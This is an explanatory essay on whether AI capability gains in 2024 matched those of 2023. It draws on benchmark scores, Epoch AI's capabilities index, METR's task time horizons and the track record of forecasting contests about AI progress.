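# Could AI progress in 2024 match 2023? The forecasts, the research spending and the results

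## The question at the end of 2023

Between November 2022 and December 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) went from a specialist subject to a consumer product with tens of millions of users. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a stronger system, GPT-4. Investors and rivals followed, and Google announced a competitor, Gemini, at the end of 2023. By late December, commentators were asking whether 2024 could bring advances as large.

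### Language models and how researchers score them

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini are all built on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers.

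Developers set those numbers by training. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the network processes a very large collection of text. At each position, the training software compares the network's prediction with the piece of text that actually follows, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. A further stage turns the raw predictor into something people can use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), this stage for GPT-4 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer.

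Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI kept GPT-4's figure secret, but outsiders have estimated what the training cost. Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini $191 million. The original 2017 transformer, the network design both are based on, cost about $900.

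A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One of the best known in 2023 was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would earn about 25%. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, from 30% to 13.6%.

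Such scores depend on how the tester presents the questions. GPT-4 saw five solved examples before each MMLU item, and a different procedure can give a different score. Some test questions may also have been in the training text. OpenAI found a minority of its exam problems there, so it scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result. A score is also weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks unlike those on the test.

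The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached by a given date. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but was not released until March 2023, so a chart of the frontier does not show the improvement during the seven months when GPT-4 existed only inside OpenAI.

### From ChatGPT to Gemini

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, for the model to imitate. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scored answers. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards answers with high scores. OpenAI acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT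 sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers.

OpenAI did not expect much of the launch. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days and, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), reached 57 million by the end of December 2022. The well-known figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS and not a count by OpenAI. Even allowing for a large error in that estimate, the growth was unusual. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years.

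On 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. Microsoft had already invested in 2019 and 2021, and it now promised to spend more on the supercomputers that train OpenAI's models.

GPT-4 followed in March. On a simulated bar exam, the test that lawyers in the United States must pass, it scored in around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 solved 67.0% and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts, people preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2%. The gains were uneven, though. Both models got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English language, and both were below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

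Over the rest of the year other companies, including OpenAI's young rivals Anthropic and Inflection, raised large sums to compete. Funding for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, came to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Private investment in AI as a whole fell in the same year, so investors were shifting towards generative AI.

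Google announced Gemini on 6 December, and Fortune (2023) expected it to sharpen a competition already a year old. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, claimed that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 widely used benchmarks. Its 90.0% on MMLU is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 86.4%, because Google used what it called a new approach to the benchmark, which let the model reason before answering. Google put a smaller version, Gemini Pro, into its chatbot Bard and promised Ultra for early 2024. Because the public could not yet use Ultra, its results did not move the frontier, in the strict sense of the word, in 2023.

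### Gent's three claims

In the online magazine Singularity Hub on 28 December 2023, the technology journalist Edd Gent looked back on the year and asked whether 2024 could match it. He wrote that it was hard to guess what 2024 would bring, that no one would have predicted 2023, and that the billions of dollars going into research might produce another breakthrough.

These three claims need different evidence. Records from before 2023 can confirm or refute the claim that no one would have predicted what happened that year. Gent's remark about 2023 gives some support to the claim that 2024 was hard to guess, since people who failed to foresee one year are less credible about the next. The support is weak because a surprise gives much reason to expect another only if it came from something forecasters could not have known, rather than something they knew and failed to weigh. The claim about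 money concerns cause and effect. It is slightly at odds with the other two, because if spending reliably produced progress, anyone who could see the budgets would have had a basis for a forecast.

Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan was just as wary that month. In *AI's Biggest Challenges Are Still Unsolved*, a written panel that included Fiesler, he called it "perilous to make predictions about AI". He recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. But Toyama thought forecasting a single year was less risky, and he made some predictions. The poor record of forecasts about when machines will match people does not show that one-year forecasts must fail too.

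### Ability, adoption and attention

"Progress in 2023" covered at least three things: ability (what the best systems could do), adoption (how many people used them) and attention (how much the public, companies and governments talked about AI). Commentators tended to mention them together. For example, *AI predictions 2024*, an article from Australia's national science agency (Clarke and Donnellan, 2023), mentions "extraordinary leaps in what's possible" and, in the next sentence, AI's place in public consciousness.

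The launch of ChatGPT shows that adoption does not depend only on ability, since the steepest rise in users came with a weaker system than GPT-4. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team behind the chatbot, told Manke in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out. Nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT, he said, because they already had a much stronger model. Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tried the chatbot and liked it, but they didn't rave about it. Its popularity surprised Schulman, who put it down mainly to ease of use, as people had already encountered models of similar quality in less convenient forms.

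Ability still played some part. Schulman also thought that ChatGPT made things up a little less often than earlier models, perhaps just rarely enough for people to tolerate it. If he was right, a small gain in ability can greatly increase adoption once it makes a model useful enough. All this is one insider's explanation after the fact, but the dates OpenAI gives for GPT-4's training support the central point.

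Most of the American adults who had tried ChatGPT by 2026 started after 2023, the year that made it famous. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that 18% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million weekly users.

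Attention to AI also rose steeply in 2023. Stanford HAI reported that nearly 80% of Fortune 500 companies' earnings calls mentioned AI. Mentions in legislative proceedings around the world nearly doubled, to 2,175, and the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. These numbers don't measure what a model can do. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder, who called 2023 "the year of AI hype" in the panel with Toyama, complained that visions of future AI had often crowded out the present reality.

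Someone who asks whether 2024 can match 2023 may be asking about ability, adoption or public excitement. Axios' *2024* (2023), which appeared a day before Gent's article, was mostly about adoption, specifically whether businesses would get results from systems that were expensive to run and how fast ordinary users would take them up. Gent's word "breakthrough" suggests ability, which is harder to judge from the outside because people so easily mistake public excitement for it.

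### A one-time jump or a faster rate

A step change is a rise in ability larger than the earlier trend predicts for that date. In a field that improves every year, even an impressive new model may only match the trend.

A step change can take two forms. Suppose the best systems score 100 on an open-ended scale and have been gaining 10 points a year, and next year they gain 20. After that, they may return to gaining 10 a year, from a higher level, or they may keep gaining 20.

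| End of year | Earlier trend | One-time jump | Lasting faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 160 |

After *t* years, the earlier trend gives 100 + 10*t*. The one-time jump gives 110 + 10*t* from year 1 onwards, so its lead over the trend stays at 10 points. The faster rate gives 100 + 20*t*, so its lead grows by 10 points every year. At the end of year 1, the jump and the faster rate both give 120, so no analysis of the scores up to then can distinguish them.

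In December 2023, commentators were at the end of year 1. If the year had been a one-time jump, 2024 would bring half the gain and look disappointing, although the systems would still be better than they would have been on the old trend. If it had been the start of a faster rate, 2024 would match it. Both can also happen together. A jump of 10 points, combined with a lasting rise in the rate from 10 to 15 points a year, gives 25 points in the first year and 15 in each year after. The second year's gain is then much smaller than the first's but still above the old rate, so a 2024 weaker than 2023 would not by itself have shown that the pace had returned to normal.

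Progress is hard to compare between calendar years, partly because the result depends on when companies release their models. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as training ended, its gain would have counted towards 2022, and progress in 2023 would have looked much smaller. Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 16.4 points more than GPT-3.5, so a second gain of that size was impossible. Comparing years therefore requires a scale with no maximum, which researchers can build by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty.

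### What would settle each claim

Comparing dated predictions for 2024 with what happened shows whether the year was hard to guess. The natural baseline is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. If extrapolation came close, 2024 was easier to guess than Gent supposed, at least for AI ability. He was right if extrapolation failed and informed people did no better.

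One sufficiently specific forecast from before November 2022 would refute the claim that no one would have predicted 2023. A fairer claim is that most informed people did not expect what happened, which can be tested against the recorded forecasts of experts and practised generalist forecasters. The answer may differ between what AI systems could do and how widely people used them. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI predicted its performance on most of the HumanEval programming tasks by extrapolating from models with no more than a thousandth of its compute, and the predictions were largely accurate. However, the company's employees underestimated how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week by a factor of at least ten.

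Gent's claim about money is the hardest to test, because "might" is compatible with any outcome. A stronger claim, that more spending makes large gains more likely or bigger, can be tested. This requires tracing the money into chips, training runs and researchers' experiments, and then asking which of these produced the later gains. GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT was released, so the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023 cannot explain the model that defined the year. If that money paid for a breakthrough, the breakthrough would have to appear in systems from 2024 or later.

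## How much AI systems improved in 2023 and in 2024

How AI progress in 2023 compares with progress in 2024 on a single benchmark depends on which benchmark is used. The scores here come from a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of word problems in school arithmetic, in March 2023, and progress on that benchmark seems almost to stop afterwards. Progress seems hardly to have started by then on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American mathematics competition. GPT-4 scored 1% on it, and no 2023 model in the table scored above 3%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out long working before it answers, scored 73%.

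Each test can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. According to Epoch, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, with the best models too close to the maximum to tell apart. On a harder test, weak and middling models all score near zero. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 3% on OTIS Mock AIME, two points more than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the stronger model overall. With scores that low, the difference was probably luck.

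### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number, its ability θ. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty b and a slope a. The predicted score of the model on the benchmark is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, a model 20 points above it 98%, and a model 10 points below it 12%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives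 a gentle slope.

Epoch estimates θ, a and b by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. One edition of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, so the average model had taken fewer than eight of the tests. The method works despite these gaps as long as the tests overlap in the models they cover. In Epoch's table, Meta's Llama 2 models have results on GSM8K but not on OTIS Mock AIME, and o1 has a result on OTIS Mock AIME but not on GSM8K. GPT-4 took both, scoring 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. The difference shows how much harder the second test is, which lets Epoch compare the Llama 2 models with o1 even though they share no test.

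The formula can also be rearranged to calculate ability from a score p: θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a. With a slope of 0.2, rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% both equal about 5 points of ability. Small gains near the top of a benchmark therefore reflect more improvement in ability than they appear to. The ability scale has no maximum, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Differences between ability scores are meaningful, but a 10% higher score doesn't mean that a model is 10% more able.

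### The two years on Epoch's index

Epoch AI usually leaves models from before 2023 out of its index because few benchmark results exist for them. For a study of how the pace of progress had changed, it extended the index back to December 2021, which lets readers compare 2023 and 2024 on one scale.

| End of year | Best model so far | ECI | Confidence interval | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
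| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 (December 2024) | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 | 16.5 |

On these figures, the top score rose more than twice as much in 2024 as in 2023. All of the 2023 gain came on 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and no other model in the table passed it that year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus set the next record at the end of February 2024, by less than a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June. On 12 September OpenAI released two early versions of o1, and the better of them scored 136.4. The full o1 followed in December. About 12 of the 16.5 points gained in 2024 came after the start of September.

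That last sum leaves out one doubtful entry. The extended table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 with a date in May 2024. Epoch's other edition lists two versions of the model, one from May at 126.4 and one from late September at 132.3, so the extended table seems to pair the later version's score with the earlier version's date. If the May date were right, the last four months would account for about 10 points rather than 12, still most of the year's gain. The editions also differ slightly on the other models. The edition with two Gemini entries lists GPT-4 at 125.7 and o1 at about 140.8, a gain of about 15 points for 2024.

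Comparing calendar years makes progress in 2024 look somewhat faster than it was. The frontier rose by about 7 points in the almost exactly one year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It then rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, or about 9.4 points a year, which is faster but far less than twice as fast. That rise was very uneven. The frontier gained less than a point in nearly a year after GPT-4, then almost 16 points in the nine and a half months after Claude 3 Opus.

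The figure for 2023 is also much less certain than the one for 2024. Even if GPT-4 belonged at the top of its interval and o1 at the bottom of its own, they would still be 7 points apart. The intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap. GPT-4 was clearly the better model, but the size of its lead is uncertain. If GPT-3.5 belonged near the bottom of its interval, the gain in 2023 would exceed the gain in 2024. Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023, and the calculation for 2023 starts from one of them.

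### The same comparison by length of task

A second measure uses time instead of an abstract unit. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run up to thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the rating is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the time for the 21 tasks that had no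 successful attempts.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The shape is the same as in Epoch's index. The difference is in where the difficulty of a task comes from: Epoch infers it from how AI models score, while METR measures it on people beforehand.

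According to METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. An AI system usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need far less time. AI systems fail about half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter when the required success rate was 80% instead of 50%.

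METR's original measurements, which Epoch AI reproduces, cover all the models needed for the two years.

| Model | 50% time horizon, minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5 to 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.7 | 9.5 to 34.4 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39.2 | 17.6 to 84.4 |

The horizon grew about ninefold (3.2 doublings) from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and about sevenfold (2.9 doublings) from GPT-4 to o1. The intervals are too wide to distinguish the two gains, so 2024 matched 2023 on this measure but did not clearly beat it. In minutes, the gains were very different, at about 5 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. METR counts in doublings because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and a steady exponential trend gives the same number of doublings every year.

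Progress on software tasks also had different timing within 2024 than progress on the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, before the first reasoning models, accounts for 1.8 of the year's 2.9 doublings.

METR (2026) revised its numbers in January 2026, using a set of 228 tasks that included more long ones than before. The revision lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised those of several models from 2025. METR's comparison of old and new values has no new figure for o1. Dividing o1's old 39 minutes by GPT-4's new 3.5 would mix two sets of tasks and exaggerate the growth. The original version also includes a second GPT-4, from November 2023, at 8.5 minutes, which would move some of 2024's gain into 2023. But the new version puts the two GPT-4s at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the apparent improvement during 2023 was probably noise.

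METR (2026) made a further correction in March 2026, fixing a mistake in the curve fitting. This lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it matters little here. In a separate METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise time horizons are. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single value, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

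### Testing for a change of pace

Two data points per year are too few to distinguish a faster trend from normal variation. Epoch has twice checked the whole series for a change of pace, using different methods.

Epoch AI extended the index for the first of these studies. It considered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted one straight line to these records, then two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

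Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. In 2,000 repetitions on randomly resampled data, it scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. This is fairly good evidence of some speed-up, but its size and date are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

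The second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, appeared in April 2026 and covered four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, using the same kind of formula as the ECI. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, where models write machine-learning code and get only five attempts and no outside tools.

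Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure: a single straight line, a line that could have a break, two unconnected lines (one for reasoning models and one for all the others), and five curves that bent upwards. Those five ranged from a very gentle bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later models. They then added one model at a time to the data, refitting and testing the curves until no later models remained. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which drew a straight line from each record to the next so that a company could not make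 progress look faster by releasing models more often.

On three of the four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. The two unconnected lines predicted best on these measures. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape or rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent training at work under such tight limits. It also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

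### Why the two studies date the change differently

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch's first study. The study's method partly explains the early date. It required the two fitted lines to meet, so the curve could bend but not jump. If the frontier actually jumped in September and also began to rise faster, the later, steeper line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier line before September. The gap in years would be the size of the jump divided by the difference between the two slopes. Epoch's slopes differ by 7.1 points a year, so a jump of only 3 points would move the crossing back by about five months, to April.

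The Gemini entry skews the results in the same direction. It pairs a September score with a May date, which makes the frontier seem to climb well before any reasoning model existed. With the correct date, Gemini 1.5 Pro would never have held the record, because an early version of o1 had already scored higher.

In the April 2026 study, the two lines did not have to meet, so the fit could show a sudden jump. The researchers did not search for the date of the change either, because it followed from how they had sorted the models beforehand into reasoning and non-reasoning models. This split predicted better than the alternatives, which is a reason to think it captures a real difference, but it does not show that written-out reasoning was the cause. Epoch notes that developers also began to use more computation per answer, and more reinforcement learning, within the same few months. Claude 3.5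 Sonnet had already more than tripled GPT-4's time horizon by June, so something besides reasoning models was contributing to progress in 2024, at least in software.

### Doubts about the acceleration

All three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, as Epoch AI itself points out. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have focused on them. AI systems may not have improved any faster than before at writing or legal advice. Even within programming, the acceleration may not be general, since WeirdML V2 consists of coding tasks and showed none.

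METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied time horizons to existing benchmarks in other areas and found none in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Tesla's self-driving software improved slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as a changing environment or limited resources. The models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. These results make it less likely that progress was confined to tidy problems. But they concern steady growth, so they provide little evidence about whether growth outside mathematics and code sped up in 2024.

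Another doubt is about the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always stands for the same amount of ability. In the ECI, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 88% to 95% because of the function σ. Other functions of a similar shape might fit the scores just as well but would space the models differently. METR's measure has the same problem, because progress can be counted in minutes or in doublings. If the units are a convention, so is the statement that 2024 brought 16 points and 2023 brought 7, and rescaling could turn any acceleration into a steady rise.

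Lewis grants that replacing σ with another reasonable function would mostly change small gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad picture. Some of the evidence does not need a common scale. On OTIS Mock AIME, the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May, August and November 2024 all scored 6%. The two early versions of o1 released in September scored 31% and 47%, and the full model released in December scored 73%. Any scale that keeps the models in order will show a large change on that test in late 2024. However, this is only one test, in the subject where reasoning models are strongest.

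More specifically, Lewis argues that the ECI and the time horizon may both show an acceleration because they share a flaw. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and problems with many steps. The ECI is based on the assumption that all benchmarks measure one general ability. If the newer ones mainly measure reasoning, the ECI gives reasoning more weight than it used to, and models that are good at reasoning score above the old trend partly because of what the tests cover. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, which fits this account, though he describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

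METR's tasks are similarly divided. He estimates that about a quarter are single steps that take a person less than a minute, and the rest are mostly longer projects. To complete a project, a model must get many steps right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row in 36% of attempts, and at 98% per step it does so in 67%. Steady improvement per step could therefore look like an acceleration once models had mastered the single steps and begun to complete some of the projects.

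The dates do not fit this explanation well. In METR's original results, as Epoch AI lists them, GPT-3.5 averaged a 21% success rate and GPT-4 averaged 36%. The frontier therefore crossed the seam with GPT-4 in March 2023, about a year and a half before the break that Epoch found in the time horizons. The best success rate then rose from 36% to only 40% during the rest of 2023, and from 40% to 56% in 2024. Because this speed-up occurred on a fixed set of tasks after the frontier had passed the seam, the seam cannot explain all of it.

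This criticism is harder to dismiss for the ECI. Checking it properly would require a broad set of tests from before 2024 that were not chosen with reasoning models in mind and on which GPT-4 scored low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. Many of the tests available by then resembled GSM8K, on which GPT-4 was already within 8 points of the maximum score.

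## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Since 2019 several groups have collected dated forecasts of benchmark scores and compared them with the results. These records are the best evidence on Gent's claims that no one would have predicted 2023 and that 2024 was hard to guess.

### How to judge a forecast of a score

A forecaster who names one exact number will almost always be wrong, so the organisers of forecasting contests usually ask for a probability distribution, which shows how likely the forecaster thinks each result is. For example, a forecaster might give the best MMLU score a year from now a 10% chance of being below 60%, a 50% chance of being below 70% and a 90% chance of being below 80%. Her median is 70%, because she thinks the result is equally likely to fall on either side of it. Her 80% interval runs from 60% to 80%, and the regions beyond it are the tails. If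 the best score turns out to be 75%, her forecast was a little low, whereas a score of 88% would be far out in her upper tail, where she thought the result had very little chance of falling.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many questions, about 80% of the results fall inside her 80% intervals. She should still miss about one time in five, so a single result outside one of her intervals proves little. The results should also be spread evenly across the percentiles of her forecasts. If most of them land near the top, she underestimates progress.

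A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless, simply by giving very wide intervals. Scoring rules therefore reward forecasts for putting a lot of probability on what actually happens. The log score is the logarithm of that probability. On a yes-or-no question, someone who believes the chance is p and reports q expects a score of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting honestly. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and prizes are usually based on them.

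Trend extrapolation is one baseline for judging forecasters. An even simpler one is the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value. Both take almost no effort to produce, so human forecasters are only worth consulting if they do better.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started a forecasting contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had helped create from school mathematics competition problems. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the program.

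The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected the record to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* describes as significantly outside their prediction intervals. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected and recognition of altered images somewhat slower, but both results fell within a range they had considered possible.

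The error in the MATH forecast depended heavily on the date. Google's Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing only partly excuses the forecasters, who should have allowed for a sudden jump before the closing date but gave one this large almost no chance.

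Part of the error also came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that without this limit the MMLU result might have fallen inside his 90% interval, but he did not think removing it would have fixed his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without the limit. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% in 2026, but the best score reached that level in 2022.

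Forecasts for June 2023 were much better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022 and later compared them with forecasts from the same date on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the result on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. He had therefore given a chance of about one in three to an MMLU score higher than GPT-4's. The Metaculus forecasts were similar but slightly more optimistic, and Steinhardt judged them slightly better than his own.

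Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August to make their forecasts and could read Steinhardt's predictions. They predicted the MATH result well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their forecast distribution. In July their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

Gent's claim that no one would have predicted 2023 is false for these two scores. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of it with further training in mathematics set the MATH record. More than four months before ChatGPT came out, Steinhardt and the Metaculus users had published forecasts that comfortably included both results. They had not predicted ChatGPT's popularity, though, and two good forecasts could be partly luck. Steinhardt pointed out that the sample was small.

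A question's rules also affect which forecasts look accurate. The system that scored 69.6% on MATH could score about ten points more with a technique that broke the contest's rules on training data. The timing of a forecast matters as much as its precision. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a median forecast of 86.6%, with half the probability between 85.6% and 87.9%. The true score was 86.4%, but a range that narrow probably dates from shortly before the question closed, when GPT-4's score was already public. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3%, and the result was just below the middle half of the distribution. Neither forecast is good evidence of skill at predicting a year ahead.

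### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 and covered many subjects besides AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for it. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions about world events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had incentives to share their best arguments. After four months of discussion, neither group had much changed the other's mind about the long-term dangers.

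Forecasters in the XPT could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The questions on MATH and MMLU were about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. The XPT is therefore better evidence of how predictable 2024 was from two years away than of how predictable 2023 was.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to the progress AI systems made on four tests. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

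| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four forecasts together are stronger evidence of error than any one alone, since events with a 20% chance often happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts a chance of about 3 in 100,000. The outcomes were not independent, because general progress in language models makes all of them more likely. But the chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

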